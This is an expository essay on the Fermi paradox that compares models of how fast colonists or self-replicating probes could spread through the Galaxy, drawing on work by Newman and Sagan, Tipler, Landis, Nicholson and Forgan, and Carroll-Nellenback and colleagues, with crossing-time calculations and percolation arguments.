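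Newman and Sagan would object to the dates, because they doubt that many nearby stars with habitable planets are much older than the Sun, and they expect intelligence to take billions of years to evolve. But Ellery cites an estimate that stars in the habitable part of the Galaxy are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Sun. That leaves plenty of time for other civilizations to have arisen before ours, unless intelligence usually evolves much more slowly than it did here.

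### The reply to Tipler

The diffusion model depends on settlers having children, so it isn't an obvious answer to Tipler's probes. Sagan and Newman replied to him in 1983 with *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. According to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, that paper is the source of Sagan's line that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". The line is right if nobody has looked properly, and Ellery agrees that nobody has mapped the Solar System well enough to rule out small probes. But it is a poor defense against Hart, because large numbers of colonists on Earth would be hard to miss.

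In a 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, Tipler wrote that he and Sagan had both calculated that a civilization would explore or colonize the whole Galaxy less than a billion years after starting. The front speed in the 1978 report implies 26 billion years, but the same inputs give 1.3 billion when ships jump the gaps, which isn't far from Tipler's figure. Tipler complained that Sagan avoided the conclusion by assuming that advanced civilizations have everything they need at home.

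The best-known argument in Sagan and Newman's 1983 paper is that a wise civilization would never build self-replicating probes. Wiley's (2011) *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* describes their fear that a mutated probe might wipe out its makers, or escape its limits on reproduction and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into copies of itself. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* adds that they worried about any other species the probes might meet.

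This argument doesn't depend on interstellar travel being hard. If anything, it assumes that travel is feasible, since a machine that can't cross interstellar space is no threat to the Galaxy. It also works only if every civilization accepts it. If a single reckless one ignored it, uncontrolled probes would fill the Galaxy, which would be even harder to reconcile with Fact A than controlled ones.

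One possible reply is that cautious civilizations would stop reckless ones. In his letter, Tipler attributes to Sagan the view that an advanced civilization would prevent intelligent machines from spreading, and the 1978 report already mentions a possible "Codex Galactica" enforced throughout the Galaxy. But the enforcers would have to reach every system where somebody might build a probe, which they couldn't do if civilizations spread as slowly as Newman and Sagan say.

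In his 1982 letter to Physics Today, Benford suggested, less ambitiously, that civilizations might keep their machines within a few hundred parsecs of home. The Galaxy could then contain thousands of such zones with little overlap. His proposal again requires every civilization to control its machines, which Benford himself expected to mutate.

### Can the makers keep probes under control?

Tipler accepted that copying errors were dangerous but thought engineers could prevent them. A probe could check its instructions after copying, and a faulty copy would not start. Wiley supports this with a comparison to cancer. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, one per star, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime. Many people never get cancer, even though nobody designed their cells. Wiley therefore puts the risk of a runaway probe in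 the whole Galaxy at about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even without engineered safeguards.

That estimate assumes that copying an entire factory is as reliable as dividing a cell, but nobody knows whether it is. Selection also favors errors that remove a probe's limit on copying, because a probe without the limit leaves more descendants than one that keeps it. The same problem affects Ellery's built-in limit on generations, which he modeled on the one in living cells. In his 2022 editorial, *The prospect of von neumann probes*, he mentions that cancers sometimes evade the natural limit, and calls for several layers of protection.

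Others have suggested that mutation would stop the probes instead of making them spread uncontrollably. The astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand argued in 2005 that some probes would evolve into predators and eat the rest. Three readers had made much the same point in Physics Today in 1982. A finished probe would be a convenient source of refined materials for a predator. Wiley replies that the predators would never catch up, because the other probes are always moving outward and predators also have to stop to reproduce. He seems to be right about the leading edge, and if predators did keep up with it, they would arrive here too.

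In his letter, Tipler also objected on moral grounds to controlling the machines. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would be a person, and that nobody may restrict a person's reproduction because of what they are made of. His argument needs only one other civilization to share this view.

### Probes don't have to fill a planet

Wiley complains that later modelers left out self-replicating probes because of Sagan and Newman's paper, and he contrasts deliberate exploration with the "mere population diffusion" of colonists. Ellery also holds that models of colonization don't apply to probes. Jones didn't think the difference mattered much. In Physics Today, he and Barham Smith called colonization by von Neumann machines "very silly", because humans would soon follow any sophisticated probe and would fill the Galaxy within 100 million years anyway.

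Newman and Sagan themselves wrote that the slow spread of settlement doesn't rule out exploratory missions to particular targets. They thought settled worlds might be only a few parsecs away, with ships that could get here fairly quickly. They thought none had come because nobody out there knows about us yet, and that our radar and television signals might change that within a century. But Tipler's probes would visit every star, whether or not their builders knew about us.

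The growth limits hardly apply to such a machine. A colony in the table above waits until it has 4 billion people, but a probe has to build only a few copies of itself. If that takes 1,000 years, a probe that flies at 0.1c can reach another star 10 light-years away about 1,100 years after it arrives at the first. At 90 km/s, the flight alone takes about 33,000 years, which is nearly all of the total time. Ship speed therefore matters much more for probes than for Newman and Sagan's colonists, whose rate of spread it hardly affects.

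## How long would slow probes take to fill the Galaxy?

For self-replicating probes, the crossing time is easy to estimate. Each hop takes the flight time plus the waiting time, so the settlement front moves at

front speed = d / (d/v + T)

where d is the distance between stars, v is the probe's speed, and T is the time it needs to build and launch its copies.

### Tipler's estimate

Tipler assumes that stars are 5 light-years apart and that probes travel at 0.05c, with a wait of 100 years at each star. Each hop lasts 200 years, so the front advances 0.025 light-years a year and crosses the 100,000-light-year disc in 4 million years. For his slow chemical probe, which travels at 3 × 10⁻⁴ c, he estimates about 300 million years.

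The table applies the formula to a range of speeds, always with 5-light-year hops.

| Probe speed | Flight time per hop | Waiting time | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05c | 100 years | 100 years | 4 million years |
| 0.01c | 500 years | 1,000 years | 30 million years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ c (90 km/s) | 16,700 years | 1,000 years | 350 million years |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ c (18 km/s, about Voyager's speed) | 83,000 years | 1,000 years | 1.7 billion years |
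| 10⁻⁵ c (3 km/s) | 500,000 years | none | 10 billion years |

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* puts the time to cross the Galaxy at 10 million years for probes travelling at 0.01c. It concludes that the crossing time is at least 1,000 times shorter than the age of the Galaxy, even with slow launches and many failures. But the 10 million years includes only flight time. If probes waited 1,000 years at each star, the crossing would take three times as long. The Galaxy's age would then be about 300 times the crossing time, which is still a comfortable margin.

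### How slow is too slow?

The disc is 20,000 of these hops across, so a crossing would take 10 billion years, roughly the age of the Galaxy, if each hop took 500,000 years. A probe that spent all of that time in flight would be moving at 3 km/s, a sixth of Voyager's speed. At Tipler's 90 km/s, a probe could spend more than 480,000 years at each star before launching a copy, and the probes would still cross the disc in 10 billion years.

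Probes would have had less than ten billion years, though, because nobody could have launched one when the Galaxy was new. Kipping points to Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five small planets that are probably rocky. If evolution there had taken 4.5 billion years, as it did here, the first probes could have left 6.5 billion years ago, a figure he considers conservative. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) cites work by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver suggesting that conditions have allowed intelligent life for at least 5 billion years. With 5 billion years available, each hop can last 250,000 years, and the break-even speed rises to 6 km/s, a third of Voyager's speed.

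The objection has some force even before break-even. A front moving at Voyager's speed takes about 1.7 billion of those 5 billion years, so any one civilization could easily have started too late to reach us. But every civilization would have to have started too late. If ten civilizations arose at random times over the 5 billion years, the chance that all ten started within the last 1.7 billion is about 1 in 50,000.

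These figures all assume that the next star always lies straight ahead, that every probe works, and that no gap is too wide to cross. None of these assumptions is realistic, and several groups have run simulations to find out how much they matter.

### Detours and failures

Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman of Florida Gulf Coast University simulated colonies spreading through a three-dimensional grid. Each system had up to 26 neighbors, and at every step each colony had some chance of settling another system. Their ships flew at no more than 0.01c. According to Centauri Dreams, the colonists had travelled about 500 light-years after 250 steps, or 250,000 years, an average of 0.002c, which is a fifth of the ships' top speed. Colonies at the front competed for the same new worlds, and colonies that settled gaps behind the front didn't help it advance.

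Even so, the colonists would fill the Galaxy in under 50 million years. If the same factor of five applied to Tipler's slow probes, their crossing time would rise from 300 million years to 1.5 billion. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since part of the colonists' delay comes from colonies that don't launch at every opportunity.

Failures also slow the expansion. If a probe needs 1,000 years to build each copy and only one copy in ten survives the trip, it will take 10,000 years on average to launch one that succeeds. At 90 km/s, this raises the crossing time to about 530 million years.

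### Probes that swing around stars

Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated much slower probes, with an initial speed of 3 × 10⁻⁵ c, or 9 km/s. The probes explored a box of up to 200,000 stars, one per cubic parsec, and never failed. Nicholson and Forgan tried three strategies:

- Fly to the nearest unvisited star under the probe's own power, stopping and starting each time.
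- Take the same route but swing around each star without stopping.
- Swing around stars, but choose the next one for the biggest gain in speed.

A probe can gain speed by swinging past a star because the star is moving. The star's gravity changes only the probe's direction relative to the star, but the probe can leave faster than it arrived relative to the rest of the Galaxy. The gains shrink as the probe speeds up, because a faster probe turns less, and the top speed is around 0.01c.

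In one simulation, a single powered probe that couldn't copy itself took about 10 billion years to visit all 200,000 stars, while self-replicating probes took 5 to 10 million years. Slingshots around the nearest stars cut the self-replicating probes' time to about a million years, and this was faster than choosing the stars that gave the biggest speed boost. An earlier simulation of a lone probe, *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012), found that slingshots make it a hundred times faster but that its trip would still be very long.

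Copying therefore matters more than speed. Nicholson and Forgan cite a simulation by Rasmus Bjørk in which eight probes, each with eight smaller ones, took 292 million years to explore 4% of the Galaxy at 0.1c without replicating. Tipler's self-replicating probes would cover the whole Galaxy in about the same time at one three-hundredth of the speed.

Reaching the last 1% of the stars added about 40% to the time for powered flight, partly because of a flaw in the probes' instructions. The first free probe claimed the next star, and the others then avoided that star even if they were much closer to it.

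Nicholson and Forgan extrapolate their results to the whole Galaxy and get roughly 100 million years for powered probes and 10 million for slingshots. The first figure can't be right, because a probe at 9 km/s travels only 3,000 light-years in 100 million years and needs 3.3 billion years to cross the disc. They seem to have scaled up by the number of stars without checking the distance. The slingshot figure is possible only if the probes fly at their top speed nearly all the way.

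Slingshots also don't suit Tipler's probe, which has to stop to mine asteroids. Nicholson and Forgan assume their probes collect material from interstellar gas in flight. At one hydrogen atom per cubic centimeter, a square meter of scoop would gather about 50 milligrams per parsec. To collect 1,000 tons over one parsec, a probe would need a scoop of about 20,000 square kilometers, and nearly all of the material would be hydrogen and helium.

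For probes that stop at every star, 9 km/s is slow enough to make the objection fairly serious, but the stars move faster than that.

### Short range and moving stars

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues dropped the assumption that another star is always within reach. Their ships have a maximum range, only some star systems are worth settling, and the stars drift at about 30 km/s. The result depends largely on

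η = fρR³

where f is the fraction of systems that are worth settling, ρ is the density of stars, and R is the ships' range. This is roughly the number of usable systems within range. Near the Sun, a range of 10 light-years gives η = 2.3f.

If η is above about 0.88, nearly all usable systems are connected by chains of hops, and the speed of the front depends on the ships and how often they launch. With a range of 10 light-years, reaching that threshold requires at least 38% of systems to be usable. If η is below about 0.3, most settlements have no new system within reach, and the expansion would stop if the stars didn't move.

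Because stars move, settlers can wait for another usable system to come within range. If 3% of systems are usable, one drifts within 10 light-years about every 460,000 years. The settled stars also spread out, and the fastest move at around 100 km/s. The settlement front can't be slower than these stars, so it crosses the Galaxy in 300 to 400 million years at most, whatever the speed and range of the ships. The formula for the front's speed agreed well with simulations of boxes containing 10,000 usable systems.

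The front might leave many systems empty behind it, but there is plenty of time to fill them. Going from one settled system to 100 billion takes about 37 doublings, so each doubling could take 270 million years and the whole process would still finish in about 10 billion. Stars would come within a ship's range less often than once every 270 million years only if ships could not travel even a tenth of a light-year.

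This is a strong result against Newman and Sagan's slow settlement front. The limit of 300 to 400 million years is less certain, because stars in the simulated boxes move in straight lines. Real stars orbit the center of the Galaxy, so a fast star can't simply carry its settlers from one edge to the other. But the Galaxy's rotation also mixes stars, because those closer to the center complete their orbits sooner. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2021) simulated a whole rotating galaxy in *The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III*. The settlers filled it quickly, even with infrequent launches and short ranges.

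### Colonies that stop expanding

In a better version of the objection, the ships are fast enough but many colonies never launch any. Geoffrey Landis, then at NASA's Lewis Research Center, proposed it in 1993. In *The Fermi Paradox* (1998), Landis assumes that ships have a maximum range and that messages between stars take so long that every colony soon develops its own culture. Each colony settles its neighbors with probability P and otherwise stays where it is.

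This makes settlement a problem in percolation theory, which mathematicians use to study how liquids seep through porous rock. Landis's example uses a cubic grid, on which each system has six neighbors, and P = 1/3. An expanding colony can found up to five more, since one neighbor is the system it came from. If all five are free, an average of 1.7 of the new colonies will expand in turn, but many neighbors are already taken. According to Cartin (2014), *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, expansion on this grid can continue indefinitely only if P is above about 0.31.

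Below the threshold, colonies that don't expand eventually completely surround those that want to. Above it, some colonists keep expanding forever, but they leave voids surrounded by colonies that have stopped. Close to the threshold, these voids can be arbitrarily large, and Earth could be in one.

Landis has a better answer to Hart than most. Hart said that a mechanism that works 90% of the time isn't enough to explain Fact A. In Landis's model, one that works 70% of the time is enough to stop a civilization from spreading, because the colonies that stay at home block the others, without any agreement between cultures. As Wiley notes, civilizations must still be few enough that the regions they settle don't add up to the whole Galaxy.

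The threshold depends on how far ships can fly. Cartin calculates that the average system near the Sun has six neighbors within 3 parsecs and 26 within 5. With 26 targets in range, a much smaller share of colonies has to keep expanding. He also replaced Landis's grid with the real positions of 5,481 star systems within 40 parsecs of us. In this model, colonists could settle many of these systems without reaching the Solar System if P or the ships' range was low enough. But his catalogue is missing many faint stars, especially distant ones, so some of the gaps that stopped his colonists may not exist.

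The main weakness of Landis's model is that colonies, unlike Hart's Vegans, never change their minds about expanding. Wiley repeated the simulation with P = 1/3 and gave each colony a 1% chance per step of switching between expanding and staying put. The shell broke, and the colonists eventually reached every system. A dead colony also leaves a hole in the shell, so letting colonies die had a similar effect, as long as they didn't die too quickly. Landis had expected such additions to leave the voids intact.

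The colonies in the shell don't have to change their minds often, either. If there are 1,000 of them, and each changes its mind once every 10 million years on average, the first will do so after about 10,000 years.

In Hair and Hedman's simulation, colonies get a new chance to expand at every step, and most of the large voids fill up. The largest void remaining in several runs of 250,000 years was about 30 light-years across. Hair and Hedman conclude that Landis's explanation fails, because we would have noticed radio signals from neighbors that close. This argument is weak because radio searches have covered very little so far. A better argument is that 250,000 years is a short time, and nothing in their model would keep the remaining voids empty.

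The motion of the stars also makes voids less likely to last. At 30 km/s, a star crosses 30 light-years in about 300,000 years, so the wall around a void drifts apart. Colonists trapped inside a shell will eventually come near empty systems. In Nautilus, Jason Wright, one of Carroll-Nellenback's co-authors, makes the same point about settlements in general.

The physicist Kinouchi has since proposed another percolation model, in which colonization is slow and leaves large voids, as a possible reason why radio searches have found nothing. But these models don't fit Tipler's probes very well. Landis expects colonies to stop expanding because they develop their own cultures, whereas a probe copies its instructions along with its hardware, so P for probes is mostly the chance that the machine works.

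### A full Galaxy with an empty Earth

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find that settlers fill the Galaxy quickly, and also that the Earth could go unvisited for a long time. These results are compatible because the first is about how soon settlers can reach a system, and the second is about whether anyone is living there at a given moment. If settlements die out, there will always be some empty systems. The fraction of usable systems that are occupied settles at about

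X = 1 − T_L / T_S

where T_S is how long a settlement lasts and T_L is how long it typically waits before it can send a ship to another usable system.

In one of their cases, 3% of systems are usable and settlements last a million years. If ships fly 10 light-years at 0.01c, the formula gives a T_L of about 350,000 years, so roughly two-thirds of the usable systems are occupied at any time. But a given system has about a 10% chance of going a million years without settlers.

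In another case, settlements last less than 100,000 years, so most die out before their inhabitants can settle another system. But a few groups of usable systems are close together by chance, and their inhabitants keep resettling one another's systems. The space between these clusters is mostly unsettled. Here, the chance of going a million years without settlers is about 89%.

This helps the "past visits" explanation that Hart rejected. Settlers might have lived here several million years ago, geology would have erased most of the evidence, and the next settlers haven't arrived yet.

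The million-year period is somewhat arbitrary, however, because the team chose it to match roughly the longest span its simulations could cover. If arrivals are independent, the 10% chance falls to one in 10 billion over 10 million years, and the 89% chance falls to about 31%. So only the second case can explain a long absence, and it requires nearly all settlements to die out early.

The model also gives every settlement the same average lifetime. The team admits that the fastest-expanding settlements would dominate the spread. By the same reasoning, the longest-lived ones would eventually hold most of the systems, and if even a few cultures learned to last for tens of millions of years, there would be far fewer gaps. Kipping is wary of such models because one can always reconcile aliens with Fact A by adding parameters.

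The result is quite different for probes, which don't need habitable worlds. If every system is usable, a range of 10 light-years raises η to 2.3, and a probe rarely has to wait for a target to drift within range. If probes last a million years and take 1,000 years to copy themselves, then by the team's formula they would occupy more than 99% of systems at 0.01c and about 97% at Tipler's 90 km/s. Neighboring probes could replace a broken one within a few tens of thousands of years.
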